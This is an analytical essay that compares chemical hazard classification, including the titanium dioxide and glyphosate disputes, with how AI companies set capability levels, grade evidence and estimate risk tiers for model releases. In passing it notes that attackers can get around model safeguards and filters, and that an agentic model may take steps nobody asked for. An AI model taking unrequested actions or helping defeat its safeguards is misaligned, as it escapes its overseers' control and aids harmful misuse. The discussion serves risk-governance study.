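Douglas replies that scientists, like anyone else, share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes, because people act on what they say. Douglas also argues that pathologists have already made choices about the borderline slides by the time a regulator sees a table of tumour counts, and the regulator can't weigh the consequences of choices it doesn't know about.

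She doesn't think that the consequences of a mistake can serve as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. The consequences affect only how much evidence to ask for, and they hardly matter when there is almost no doubt or when a mistake would hurt nobody.

Her second reply is convincing where the choices stay hidden, but less so when scientists can show their doubts. A pathologist might report nine clear tumours and eighteen doubtful ones, and the regulator could then decide how to treat the doubtful ones. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "clear", but much less of the judgement would be hidden. An AI company could do something similar by letting the consequences of error influence the level and reporting the strength of the evidence next to it.

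### What a single label hides

A level that a company assigns as a precaution currently looks the same as one that a model has clearly reached. OpenAI writes in the introduction to its GPT-5.6 system card that it is treating the models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It explains only later that all three models reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, while the High level in biology is a precaution.

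One reader discussing *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, couldn't quite see the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out a more general limitation of capability thresholds, which stand in for risk but don't directly express the likelihood or severity of harm.

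As an illustration, imagine that AI companies published evidence grades as IARC does and gave each level one of three evidence grades, with names borrowed from IARC:

- **Strong:** testers have seen the model do the kind of thing the threshold describes, in realistic conditions.
- **Limited:** the results point towards the ability, but there is another credible explanation, such as a test that is too easy.
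- **Inadequate:** there has been too little good testing to tell either way.

Applied to the OpenAI cases, the labels might look like this:

| Model and domain | Date in 2026 | Two-part label | Main reason for the evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, biology | 9 July | High, limited evidence | Above the threshold on three of four tests, two of them possibly saturated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity | 9 July | High, strong evidence | Found serious unknown flaws in widely used systems |
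| Astra, cybersecurity | 7 August | Critical, limited evidence | Strong but preliminary results |
| Astra, cybersecurity | 1 September | Critical, strong evidence | Complete attacks on a browser and an operating system |
| Astra, biology | 3 September | High, limited evidence | Much the same pattern as GPT-5.6 |

Between August and September, Astra's level stays at Critical and only the evidence grade changes. With a single label, OpenAI would have had to either call Astra Critical in August and hide the doubt, or wait until September and hide the possible danger. The two-part label separates the severity of the threat from confidence in the evidence for it. Someone who gives more weight to Irregular's results might prefer "limited" for September too, but the disagreement would clearly be about the evidence.

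The label would also be useful for less capable models. OpenAI's present scheme assigns no level to a model that hardly anybody has tested, or to one that skilled testers have tried hard and failed to get dangerous help from. With the label, the first would be "Below High, inadequate evidence" and the second "Below High, strong evidence". Testers can't directly observe that a model lacks an ability, so strong evidence for the lower level would have to mean that thorough attempts had failed.

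One drawback of the label is that it's more complicated. Three possible results (below High, High and Critical) and three evidence grades make nine combinations in each domain. The grades also need their own boundaries, which companies and critics would argue about. The grade isn't a probability, so a company using the cost rule would still have to estimate *p* separately.

A worse problem is that a company facing an expensive delay might use the words "limited evidence" to discount a level and put off the safeguards. Under the cost rule, this would often be a mistake, because limited evidence may be more than enough to justify acting if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The single label leaves less room for this excuse.

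A company could try to prevent this by committing in advance that the level alone determines the safeguards, while the evidence grade determines what further testing is required and by when. Astra would then have had the same safeguards in August as in September, plus a deadline for settling the question. But companies write and revise their own frameworks, so a company might drop the commitment once it became expensive. Having outside assessors choose the evidence grade would help, since they would have less reason to choose "limited" for convenience.

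## Whether a hazard or a capability belongs to the thing itself

An evidence grade shows how sure the testers are, but not what they are sure about. Chemical hazard classes are supposed to describe a substance's intrinsic properties. A long court case over titanium dioxide, the white pigment in many paints, plastics and toys, depended partly on whether a cancer hazard was intrinsic. A similar problem arises in AI when a model fails a test with a small computing budget but passes it with a larger one.

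### The titanium dioxide case

In 2016 France proposed that the European Union classify titanium dioxide as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017), from the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment, supported the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. The European Commission adopted that category in 2019, but only for powders in which at least 1% of the particles are 10 micrometres across or smaller.

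The evidence came from rats. Cells called macrophages normally swallow dust in the lungs and carry it away. If a rat breathes too much dust, its macrophages fill up and slow down, dust accumulates and the lungs become chronically inflamed. The committee thought it plausible that this inflammation damages DNA and eventually causes tumours. Titanium dioxide hardly dissolves, so the solid particles cause the harm.

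The committee had two main inhalation studies. In the first, from 1985, rats developed tumours only at 250 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air. The committee wouldn't rely on this study because the rats' lungs had completely stopped clearing dust. In the second, from 1995, female rats developed lung cancer after breathing about 10 milligrams per cubic metre for 18 hours a day. The committee estimated that dust filled about 40% of the macrophages' volume in this study. It considered exposure excessive only above 60%.

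Calculating the volume of dust from its mass requires its density. The committee used the density of single particles, but very small particles of titanium dioxide clump together, and the clumps take up more room. If the clumps were two-thirds as dense as the single particles, for example, the same dust would fill 60% of the macrophages instead of 40%, and the second study would also be at the limit.

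Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued, and in 2022 the General Court of the European Union annulled the classification in *CWS Powder Coatings and Others v Commission*. The court found that the committee had made a manifest error by leaving the clumping out of its calculation, and that the hazard was not an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide.

France and the Commission appealed and lost in August 2025. In *France v CWS Powder Coatings and Others* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that required a scientific assessment. But it upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. It did not examine the second ground, because the General Court had included it only for completeness. The classification was therefore annulled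 because of how the committee had assessed one rat study, and the EU's highest court has not decided whether harm from overloaded lungs is intrinsic.

### Is the harm intrinsic?

To be classified as a carcinogen, a substance must have the intrinsic property to cause cancer, but the law doesn't define "intrinsic property". The General Court read the term literally, as a property that a substance has "in and of itself". It pointed out that the hazard came only from particles of a certain form and size, in quantities large enough to overload the lungs. ECHA's committee had conceded that this was not "intrinsic toxicity" in the classical sense, but thought the law allowed a classification based on physical characteristics.

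Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice, agreed with the committee. Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025), a law firm's commentary that welcomes the annulment, quotes Ćapeta's view that intrinsic properties include hazards from a "specific form, physical state, characteristic or use" of a substance. Ćapeta argued that a narrower reading would protect people's health less than lawmakers intended.

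The need for a large quantity is a weak reason to call a hazard extrinsic. Every poison needs some minimum dose to cause harm, and the GHS categories for acute toxicity are based almost entirely on dose. The GHS also accounts for physical form, with different cut-offs for vapours and dusts.

A better argument is that the tumours have little to do with titanium dioxide in particular. Companies told ECHA that, by the committee's reasoning, any insoluble solid would need a cancer classification. The committee accepted that the effect applies to a whole group of poorly soluble dusts with low toxicity. *Review of Lung Particle Overload, Rat Lung Cancer* (Driscoll, 2022) lists rat studies in which carbon black and talc also caused lung cancer. Particle size also seems to matter. The finer titanium dioxide used in the 1995 study caused cancer when the rats' lungs held about 39 milligrams of it,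 whereas the coarser kind used in 1985 caused none at 124 milligrams.

Still, a property can be intrinsic even if many substances share it. All strong acids burn skin, but the hazard is still intrinsic to sulphuric acid. If fine, insoluble dust can cause cancer, a cancer warning on titanium dioxide powder is accurate. The case for labelling only titanium dioxide is much weaker, because buyers might switch to another dust with the same hazard and no warning.

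A separate and probably more important doubt is whether the tumours are relevant to people at all. Driscoll reports that mice and hamsters didn't develop lung cancer under similar overload, and that studies of workers haven't shown a significant increase. An expert panel that met in Edinburgh in 2019 concluded that tumours found only in overloaded rats shouldn't count as evidence of a hazard to humans. The panel included scientists from the chemical companies BASF and Evonik as well as academics and government researchers.

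ECHA's committee had already replied to some of these objections. Workers in one large study breathed less than 0.7 milligrams per cubic metre on average, so a weak effect would be hard to detect. Heavily exposed coal miners carry as much dust in their lungs as overloaded rats do, which suggests that people can accumulate that much. Driscoll objects that coal dust contains quartz and metals that are themselves toxic. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, thinks nobody can completely rule out tumours in people after high exposure. It supports the classification as a precaution and would have liked the court to examine what "intrinsic property" means.

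### What a model can do depends on the test

A finished model's weights are fixed, like a chemical's formula, but what the model can do also depends on its instructions, its tools, how long it is allowed to work and whether it gets feedback on its mistakes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the effect of the computing budget at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models far more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow:

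| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |

The models could also submit an answer repeatedly, and when their working notes grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work, but gains were smaller on some other tests. Newer models generally made better use of a large budget, so a test with a small budget can miss much of the progress between generations.

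Suppose a model called Ash solves 40% of a set of tasks with 100,000 tokens and 45% with 10 million, while a model called Birch solves 35% and 70% with the same budgets. Ash looks more capable on the small budget, but Birch is much more dangerous in the hands of an attacker with plenty of money.

In half the runs, McFadyen and colleagues also told the model whether each answer was correct. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a test of software engineering. Whether it makes a test more realistic depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but a chemist may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether a model's advice was good.

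More computing doesn't help indefinitely. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined AI agents assigned to improve other models through further training. On a programming test, scores rose by 51.8 percentage points during the first half of the agent's token budget and by only 9.8 during the second. On school mathematics, the last 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, extra tokens helped the agent refine its original strategy but didn't lead it to a better one. Research ability can also depend on the budget. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.0 scored higher on a measure of research efficiency as it used more tokens, though this result comes from only six tasks.

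The total gain of 61.6 points on the programming test shows how much further training can change a score, but not whether the training taught the models to program or brought out an ability they already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for telling these apart. If the ability was already there, a test that missed it was a poor test of the original model, whereas if the training added it, the result is more like a new substance made from an old one. But for a developer about to publish a model's weights, the distinction hardly matters if the training is cheap, because a user can get the dangerous version either way.

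A capability can belong to a model in the way that an LD50 belongs to a poison, provided that its description includes the test conditions. An LD50 applies to a particular species and route of exposure. A capability might be stated as "solves 70% of these tasks with 10 million tokens, a code interpreter and no feedback". McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend reporting capability as a curve over a range of computing budgets. But toxicologists have a settled list of routes, while people keep inventing new ways to use a model, and better software can make an existing model more capable.

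### What corresponds to exposure

The number of people with access to a model corresponds roughly to the number of people exposed to a chemical. An app, a programming interface or a downloaded file is like a route of exposure, and a limit on use is a little like a limit on dose. Filters and refusals serve the same purpose as gloves and ventilation.

The formula hazard × exposure = risk requires that people can assess hazard and exposure separately. Gloves reduce contact with a poison without changing its LD50. But a tool that an AI company adds to its app can change both how people use the model and what the model can do, so the two factors cannot be cleanly separated.

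Safeguards are also less dependable than gloves, because attackers try to remove them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes that attackers can currently remove or get around safeguards. It concludes that some extremely capable models may pose an unacceptable risk whatever safeguards the developer adds.

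A manufacturer can recall a bad batch of solvent, and any that customers keep will eventually run out. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another for almost nothing, and the developer can't get the copies back or force their owners to add safeguards it develops later.

Unlike a solvent, which can leak but can't act on its own, a model working as an agent may take steps that nobody asked for. When Google judges the risk of a model pursuing unintended aims, it therefore considers the model's abilities and also its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, which have no close equivalent in toxicology.

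People adapt to AI models too. Most people avoid a solvent they know is dangerous, but a criminal who hears that a model is dangerous may want to use it. Someone blocked by a filter can try different wording, share whatever works or switch to another model. Caputo and colleagues therefore want developers to reassess a released model when somebody discovers a new way past its safeguards or a skilled new group of attackers appears, even if the model hasn't changed. The risk can also fall, for example when defenders fix software flaws that a model could have exploited.

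### Inherent and residual risk at Google

Google's framework makes a distinction close to the one between hazard and risk. In the inherent risk assessment, Google tests whether a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google tries to include the software tools and computing that people are likely to combine with the model, so "inherent" risk includes more than the risk from the weights alone. If the model reaches none of Google's capability levels, Google accepts the risk without going further.

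If the model reaches a misuse level, Google assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and how frequent and serious related incidents have been. Google requires this assessment before releasing the model externally, but not for using it internally or developing it further. It also requires suitable protection for the model's weights.

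Google also reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. Security for the model's weights can also be adequate if it matches what other companies provide for similar models.

This makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can already download one that is just as useful. But it causes problems when several companies reason the same way. Suppose that either of two models alone would create a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and that both together create a 1.1% chance. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, yet withdrawing both would remove all 1.1 points. The least careful company could set the standard for everyone. Caputo and colleagues make the related point that risk management concentrates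 on individual companies, while society bears their combined risk.

A chemical supplier can't remove the skull and crossbones from a poison's label just because another shop sells the same poison. Similarly, Google doesn't lower a model's capability level just because other companies' models have the same capability, but it may accept weaker safeguards at that level in that case.

### Grading by expected harm

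Caputo and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into tiers by their expected harm, expressed as "X% chance of Y harm". The tiers might be called acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. For example, they suggest that society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. A developer would assess its system repeatedly, from before training until after release. If the risk was too high, the developer could choose the least expensive safeguards that would bring the system down to a lower tier, or a regulator could require particular ones.

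Tiers are attractive mainly because they measure what people care about. They put a moderately capable model that millions of people can misuse on the same scale as a very capable one in a locked laboratory. Developers also get credit for safeguards that work, and a common unit would let governments add up the risk from different companies.

Even with perfect figures, expected harm doesn't distinguish a 50% chance of two deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. Both come to one expected death, but a government might reasonably worry more about the second. Caputo and colleagues therefore also describe a grid that keeps likelihood and severity separate.

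In their memo, they consider cybersecurity a promising place to start, because organisations already report many attacks and smaller incidents are likely to come before the worst ones. For some other risks, they expect the error bars to be unacceptably large and recommend tiers based on written scenarios. Assessors would also need to know who wants to misuse a model and how skilled those people are, and governments are better placed than companies to find that out.

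### One model, three releases

A hypothetical model called Linden is rated High in cybersecurity. Its developer tested it with good tools, further training and no refusals, so the level doesn't depend on how the developer releases it. The developer first gives 200 vetted security researchers a version without filters, then opens a filtered version to 10 million people, and finally publishes the weights.

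This example assumes that one user in 10,000 would try to misuse Linden, that 1% of those whose attempts get past the safeguards would carry out a serious attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and that each attack would cause $100 million of damage. It also assumes that the filters stop 98% of attempts and that the open weights attract the same number of people as the public version. These figures are invented, and so are the tier boundaries of $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion of expected damage a year.

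| Release | Capability level | People who would try to misuse it | People who get past the safeguards | Extra attacks a year | Expected damage a year | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | High | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | $20,000 | Acceptable |
| Filtered public access | High | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 | $20 million | Risky |
| Open weights | High | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $1 billion | Dangerous |

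The expected damage rises 50,000-fold while the capability level stays at High. The partners have the more dangerous version, but there are so few of them that the filtered public release carries a thousand times as much risk as theirs.

The tier can also change without a new release. If someone finds a trick that gets 20% of attempts past the filters instead of 2%, public access becomes "dangerous", with two attacks a year and $200 million of expected damage. The developer can respond by fixing the filters or closing accounts, but it can do neither with open weights. Google's argument about similar models would apply if another company's open model would have made 95% of the attacks possible anyway. Linden's open weights would then add only half an attack a year, or $50 million of expected damage, and fall back to "risky".

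These results are less precise than they look because the inputs are guesses. Suppose the number of people who try, their success rate and the damage per attack could each be three times higher or lower. The estimate for open weights then ranges from about $37 million to $27 billion, which covers three of the four tiers. All three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end, but a developer that wanted a lower tier could get one by lowering each guess slightly. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers that grow with the measurement error. With errors this large, a cautious buffer would put Linden's open weights in the top tier, and readers would learn little about how they compare with other models there.

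In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose as a compromise that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates could inform decisions more directly if they became more reliable. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

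For Linden, a regulator might accept at most $100 million of expected damage a year from filtered public access. If 20 attackers get past the filters each year and each successful attack costs $100 million, the regulator can accept one success a year, or a rate of 5%. Experts would then have to describe the abilities that would let one attacker in 20 succeed, and testers could look for those abilities. This method still relies on guesses, but people make them before a particular product is waiting for release, and outsiders can dispute them. The guesses would also need updating, because if 200 attackers got past the filters, the acceptable success rate would fall to 0.5%.

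## How glyphosate came to be classified in opposite ways

In 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Four other public bodies then concluded that it probably doesn't cause cancer or doesn't need a cancer classification, even though they had many of the same studies. To explain the disagreement, people had to find where the assessments diverged, which took years.

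Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need and mammals don't have. The American company Monsanto began selling it in 1974 as Roundup, and farmers used far more of it after 1996, when crops engineered to survive it went on sale. By 2012 manufacturers were producing about 720,000 tonnes a year, according to IARC's full evaluation of glyphosate in *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017).

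### IARC's three grades

Seventeen experts from 11 countries met in Lyon from 3 to 10 March 2015. IARC (2015) published the result on 20 March, with a grade for each stream of evidence:

| Evidence | Grade | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in humans | Limited | More non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, among people who had used glyphosate products |
| Cancer in animals | Sufficient | Tumours in rodents given pure glyphosate |
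| Mechanisms | Strong | DNA damage and oxidative stress |

Kathryn Guyton, a toxicologist at IARC, told Scientific American that limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals were enough to put glyphosate in Group 2A (*Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer*). The mechanistic evidence independently supported the same group. Australia's pesticide regulator, APVMA, notes in its review that IARC thought both of the mechanisms involved could operate in humans.

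Under IARC's current rules, two of these three findings are normally enough for 2A, so a critic would have to overturn two of them to change glyphosate's group. If the lymphoma studies were worthless, the animal and mechanistic evidence would still put glyphosate in 2A. It would also stay there if the animal evidence were downgraded to limited. The 2006 rules, which applied at the time, worked similarly, and IARC put the insecticide diazinon in 2A at the same meeting with only limited evidence in animals.

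### Four other answers

| Body | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | November 2015 | Is glyphosate safe enough for the European Union to renew its approval? | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans |
| Joint FAO/WHO panel on pesticide residues | May 2016 | Are the residues in food safe to eat? | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through the diet |
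| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | September 2016, revised December 2017 | Can companies go on selling it in the United States? | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |
| European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) | March 2017, confirmed May 2022 | Do its intrinsic properties call for a cancer category? | No |

The World Health Organization (WHO) helps run the second body in the table, and IARC is also part of the WHO, so two panels under the same organisation appeared to contradict each other within 14 months.

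Bayer's *EPA and Other Regulators' Assessments of IARC* presents the regulators' agreement as evidence against IARC's classification. Bayer has been defending lawsuits over Roundup since it bought Monsanto in 2018. The agreement is some evidence, because the regulators employ many toxicologists and saw more data than IARC did. But their assessments weren't independent of each other, because they relied on many of the same company studies, and both EFSA's 2015 assessment and ECHA's 2017 opinion began with reports from German authorities.

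In June 2022 a US appeals court threw out the human health part of the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate. It found that the EPA hadn't followed its own cancer guidelines or adequately supported its conclusion that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer in humans. The court didn't rule that glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA withdrew the rest of the decision that September but stood by its scientific conclusion.

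### Which studies counted

A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to pay for safety studies and give them to the regulator. Many of these studies never appear in a journal. The EPA counted 15 acceptable animal cancer studies of glyphosate and noted that IARC had considered only eight.

IARC accepts only evidence that outsiders can check. A 2013 review article by Kier and Kirkland came with an online supplement summarising 66 unpublished studies of DNA damage. IARC's working group had the conclusions and data tables, but not the original reports. It set all 66 studies aside because, according to IARC, the supplement left out details of the statistical methods, why the researchers had chosen the highest dose and whether the glyphosate had reached the tissue they were examining.

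This policy excluded a lot of reassuring evidence, but also some that pointed towards harm. In one rat study that the group couldn't evaluate, 6 of 51 females on the highest dose had malignant breast tumours, compared with 2 of 51 untreated females. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Benbrook (2019), an agricultural economist who had been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, compared the studies of DNA damage that the EPA and IARC had put in their main tables. About 99% of the EPA's unpublished company studies were negative, while about 70% of the published studies IARC used were positive. The gap is too large to be chance. Companies have an interest in negative results, but journals and academics also have a reason to prefer positive ones. The tests also differed, since companies mostly ran standard ones on pure glyphosate, while academics used a wider variety of methods,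 some less established, and often tested the commercial products.

Both policies on evidence are defensible. A regulator that ignored the company studies would lose some of the largest experiments, which often include records for each animal that no journal article would print. But a reader can't check a conclusion that depends on a confidential report. In 2019 the General Court of the European Union ordered EFSA to release parts of the glyphosate studies it had withheld. The ruling helped outsiders, but it came more than three years after EFSA's conclusion.

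### Pure glyphosate and Roundup

The glyphosate products that farmers spray also contain surfactants, soap-like chemicals that help the glyphosate get into the plant. IARC cites a count of more than 750 glyphosate products on sale in the United States.

These other ingredients can matter. In one experiment, a commercial mixture caused a kind of DNA damage in the livers and kidneys of mice, but glyphosate alone didn't. Another study found more chromosome damage in the bone marrow of mice given a commercial product, while a study of rats given glyphosate found none. EFSA was assessing glyphosate as an ingredient, so a harmful surfactant would be a reason to restrict the surfactant rather than glyphosate. IARC was interested in people's actual exposures.

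The surfactants in Roundup don't explain the whole dispute, because IARC and the regulators also disagree about pure glyphosate. IARC had anticipated this explanation, and reports that the animal evidence was sufficient for pure glyphosate and that the evidence of DNA damage was strong for both the pure chemical and the mixtures. If the surfactants were responsible for all of these effects, IARC's grades for pure glyphosate would be wrong.

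The evidence from exposed people is also more mixed than the word "strong" might suggest. Researchers in Colombia took blood from people in three regions before and after aircraft sprayed glyphosate products, and a marker of chromosome damage rose in all three. But the size of the increase didn't match how heavily each region had been sprayed, and people who reported direct contact with the spray didn't have a clearly higher rate overall. In Ecuador, 24 people tested within two months of spraying had more broken DNA strands than a comparison group, while 92 people tested two years after the last spraying had normal chromosomes. Temporary damage could explain both Ecuadorian results, but so could a chance finding in the smaller study.

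### Four tumours in two hundred mice

The statistics matter most for the animal evidence. In one of the mouse studies that IARC relied on, groups of 50 males received 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day. Four mice in the highest-dose group had haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, compared with none in the other three groups.

One way to analyse this is to compare only the untreated mice with those on the highest dose. There are four tumours among these 100 mice. If glyphosate had no effect, the probability that all four would be in the treated group is

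(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 5.9%

This is slightly above the usual 5% cut-off, so the result isn't statistically significant. A trend test instead asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, and it uses all four groups. The probability that all four tumours among 200 mice would be in the top group is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.36%

So the same four mice stand out in one test but not in the other. The trend test is generally better at detecting an effect that grows with dose, because it uses all the animals instead of half. IARC counted the trend as evidence.

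The disagreement began with the choice of statistical test. The German institute that prepared EFSA's assessment had at first relied mainly on comparisons between pairs of groups. When it added trend tests, it also found significant results, but the European assessors still didn't think glyphosate had caused the tumours. They pointed out that the increases weren't consistent across studies, were often within the range that laboratories had seen in untreated animals, and in some cases appeared only at extremely high doses.

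A second mouse study had been disputed since the 1980s. It initially reported kidney tumours in three of the 50 males on the highest dose, about 4,800 mg/kg a day, and in none of the untreated males. In 1985 the EPA classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen because of this study. A pathologist working for Monsanto then re-examined the slides and reported a tumour in one untreated mouse, but other pathologists disagreed about whether it was there. By 1991 the EPA had moved glyphosate to the group for chemicals with evidence that they do *not* cause cancer. IARC used later counts that included the disputed tumour (1 of 49, 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50, from the lowest dose to the highest) and still found a significant trend.

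IARC gives weight to these results because the tumours are very rare in untreated mice. The best objection is that researchers looked for many different tumours. If they ran 20 valid tests on each sex in each of ten studies, about 20 of the 400 tests would be significant at the 5% level even if glyphosate had no effect.

Crump and colleagues (2020) tried to allow for this in ten rodent studies. They repeatedly shuffled the animals between dose groups and found at least as many significant trends as in the real data in roughly 8 to 12% of the shuffles. They also found more evidence of tumours declining with dose than increasing. Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised IARC's working group, analysed 13 studies in the same year and reported 37 significant findings, some of which recurred in animals of the same strain and sex. Recurrence is a good reason to take a finding seriously,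 because chance alone is unlikely to produce significant results in the same organ repeatedly. But someone still has to decide which studies are similar enough to compare and which tumours to count together.

Kabat (2022), a cancer epidemiologist and critic of IARC, quotes a harsher charge from the statistician Robert Tarone, that the working group had to exclude completely exculpatory rodent evidence to rate the animal evidence "sufficient". The group did leave out studies that might have weakened its case, but "had to" implies that it left them out to reach that rating. Its rule against evidence that outsiders can't check would have excluded some of those studies whatever the group wanted to conclude.

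### Farmers and lymphoma

The human studies use two main designs. In a case-control study, researchers find people with lymphoma and people without it, and ask both about their past use of pesticides. This is a quick way to study a rare disease, but patients may search their memories harder than healthy people do. In a cohort study, researchers record exposure, then wait to see who becomes ill. Cohort studies avoid that bias but require many people and a lot of time.

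In 2015 most of the studies that linked glyphosate to lymphoma were case-control studies. The main cohort study, the Agricultural Health Study of pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina, had found no link. IARC didn't think this result outweighed the others, because the researchers had followed people for only a short time and few cancers had yet appeared. Its working group combined all the studies, including the cohort study, and found a relative risk of 1.3, meaning that lymphoma was 30% more common among people who had used glyphosate than among those who hadn't.

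Longer follow-up has since weakened IARC's reason for discounting the cohort. Andreotti and colleagues (2018) reported on 54,251 people who had joined the Agricultural Health Study between 1993 and 1997. Of these, 575 had developed lymphoma, up from only 92 in the earlier report. The researchers compared the most heavily exposed quarter of glyphosate users with people who had never used it.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined this cohort with five case-control studies. They reasoned that a real effect should be clearest in the most heavily exposed people, so they took the highest exposure group from each study where they could. Leon and colleagues (2019) pooled the American cohort with two from France and Norway, totaling more than 300,000 agricultural workers.

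| Study | Comparison | Relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC's combined analysis, 2015 | Users and non-users | 1.30 | 1.03–1.65 |
| Andreotti and colleagues, 2018 | Heaviest users and non-users | 0.87 | 0.64–1.20 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Most exposed and unexposed | 1.41 | 1.13–1.75 |
| Leon and colleagues, 2019 | Users and non-users | 0.95 | 0.77–1.18 |

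Zhang and colleagues got a higher figure partly because they used a relative risk of 1.12 from the American cohort instead of 0.87. Andreotti and colleagues had calculated both, and the higher one counted only exposure from at least 20 years earlier, in case lymphoma takes that long to develop. Either figure was a reasonable choice. Several of the case-control studies recorded only whether people had ever used glyphosate, so their "most exposed" groups included people who had used it once or twice.

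The cohort study relied on the pesticide use people reported when they joined and at one later interview. More than a third didn't complete that interview, so the researchers had to estimate their missing exposures. American use of glyphosate rose from under 4,000 tonnes in 1987 to over 80,000 in 2007, so someone who rarely used it in 1995 could have become a heavy user ten years later. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller.

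If glyphosate did cause the 41% increase, it would raise a typical person's lifetime risk from about 2% to about 2.8%. That would matter to a farmer, but modest biases could produce or hide an increase that small. "Limited" still seems a fair grade, though it is harder to defend than it was in 2015.

Some of the disagreement over the human studies was about wording. EFSA called the evidence for a link with lymphoma "very limited" and inconclusive. The German institute found no unequivocal evidence of a clear and strong link. IARC's defenders replied that the institute's finding meant the evidence wasn't *sufficient*, and IARC hadn't claimed that it was.

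### Hazard and risk

Part of the explanation is that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk. IARC cites a study of 48 farmers in which the highest estimated dose absorbed from a day's spraying was 0.004 mg per kilogram of body weight. The mice with blood vessel tumours had swallowed 1,000 mg per kilogram a day. If they absorbed about 30% of it, as rats do at lower doses, their daily dose was about 75,000 times the farmer's. Glyphosate could therefore cause cancer in those mice and still pose a negligible risk to someone eating bread that contains traces of it.

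That is close to what the joint FAO/WHO panel concluded. It couldn't rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but thought people were unlikely to get cancer from the amounts in food, so the panel and IARC could both be right.

ECHA, though, doesn't consider exposure when it classifies chemicals, and it still disagreed with IARC. It applies the European version of the GHS criteria, under which IARC's grade for the animal evidence would normally have led to Category 1B, and even limited evidence to Category 2. ECHA gave glyphosate no cancer category, so it must have judged the studies differently. EFSA also used the word "hazard" in its 2015 conclusion.

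Governments and companies had good reason to like the hazard-versus-risk explanation, because it implied that nobody had made a mistake. But it can't settle whether IARC or ECHA interpreted the mouse studies correctly.

### The Ramazzini study

A 2025 rat study addressed several of these disagreements at once. Panzacchi and colleagues at the Ramazzini Institute, an independent cancer research centre in Italy, gave rats pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products, one sold in Europe and one in the United States. They tested each at three doses in drinking water. Including an untreated group, there were ten groups of 51 males and 51 females, or 1,020 rats in all.

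Exposure began before birth, through the mothers, and continued for two years. Most older studies started with young adult animals. The lowest dose, 0.5 mg/kg a day, matched the European Union's acceptable daily intake, the amount regulators consider safe for a person to consume every day for life. European regulators had considered the highest dose, 50 mg/kg a day, harmless to animals.

The researchers reported increases in benign and malignant tumours in rats exposed to either pure glyphosate or the products, at many sites including the blood, skin, liver, thyroid and nervous system. About half of the leukaemia deaths in the exposed groups occurred before the rats were a year old. The institute had seen no leukaemia that early in more than 1,600 untreated rats of the same strain from earlier studies.

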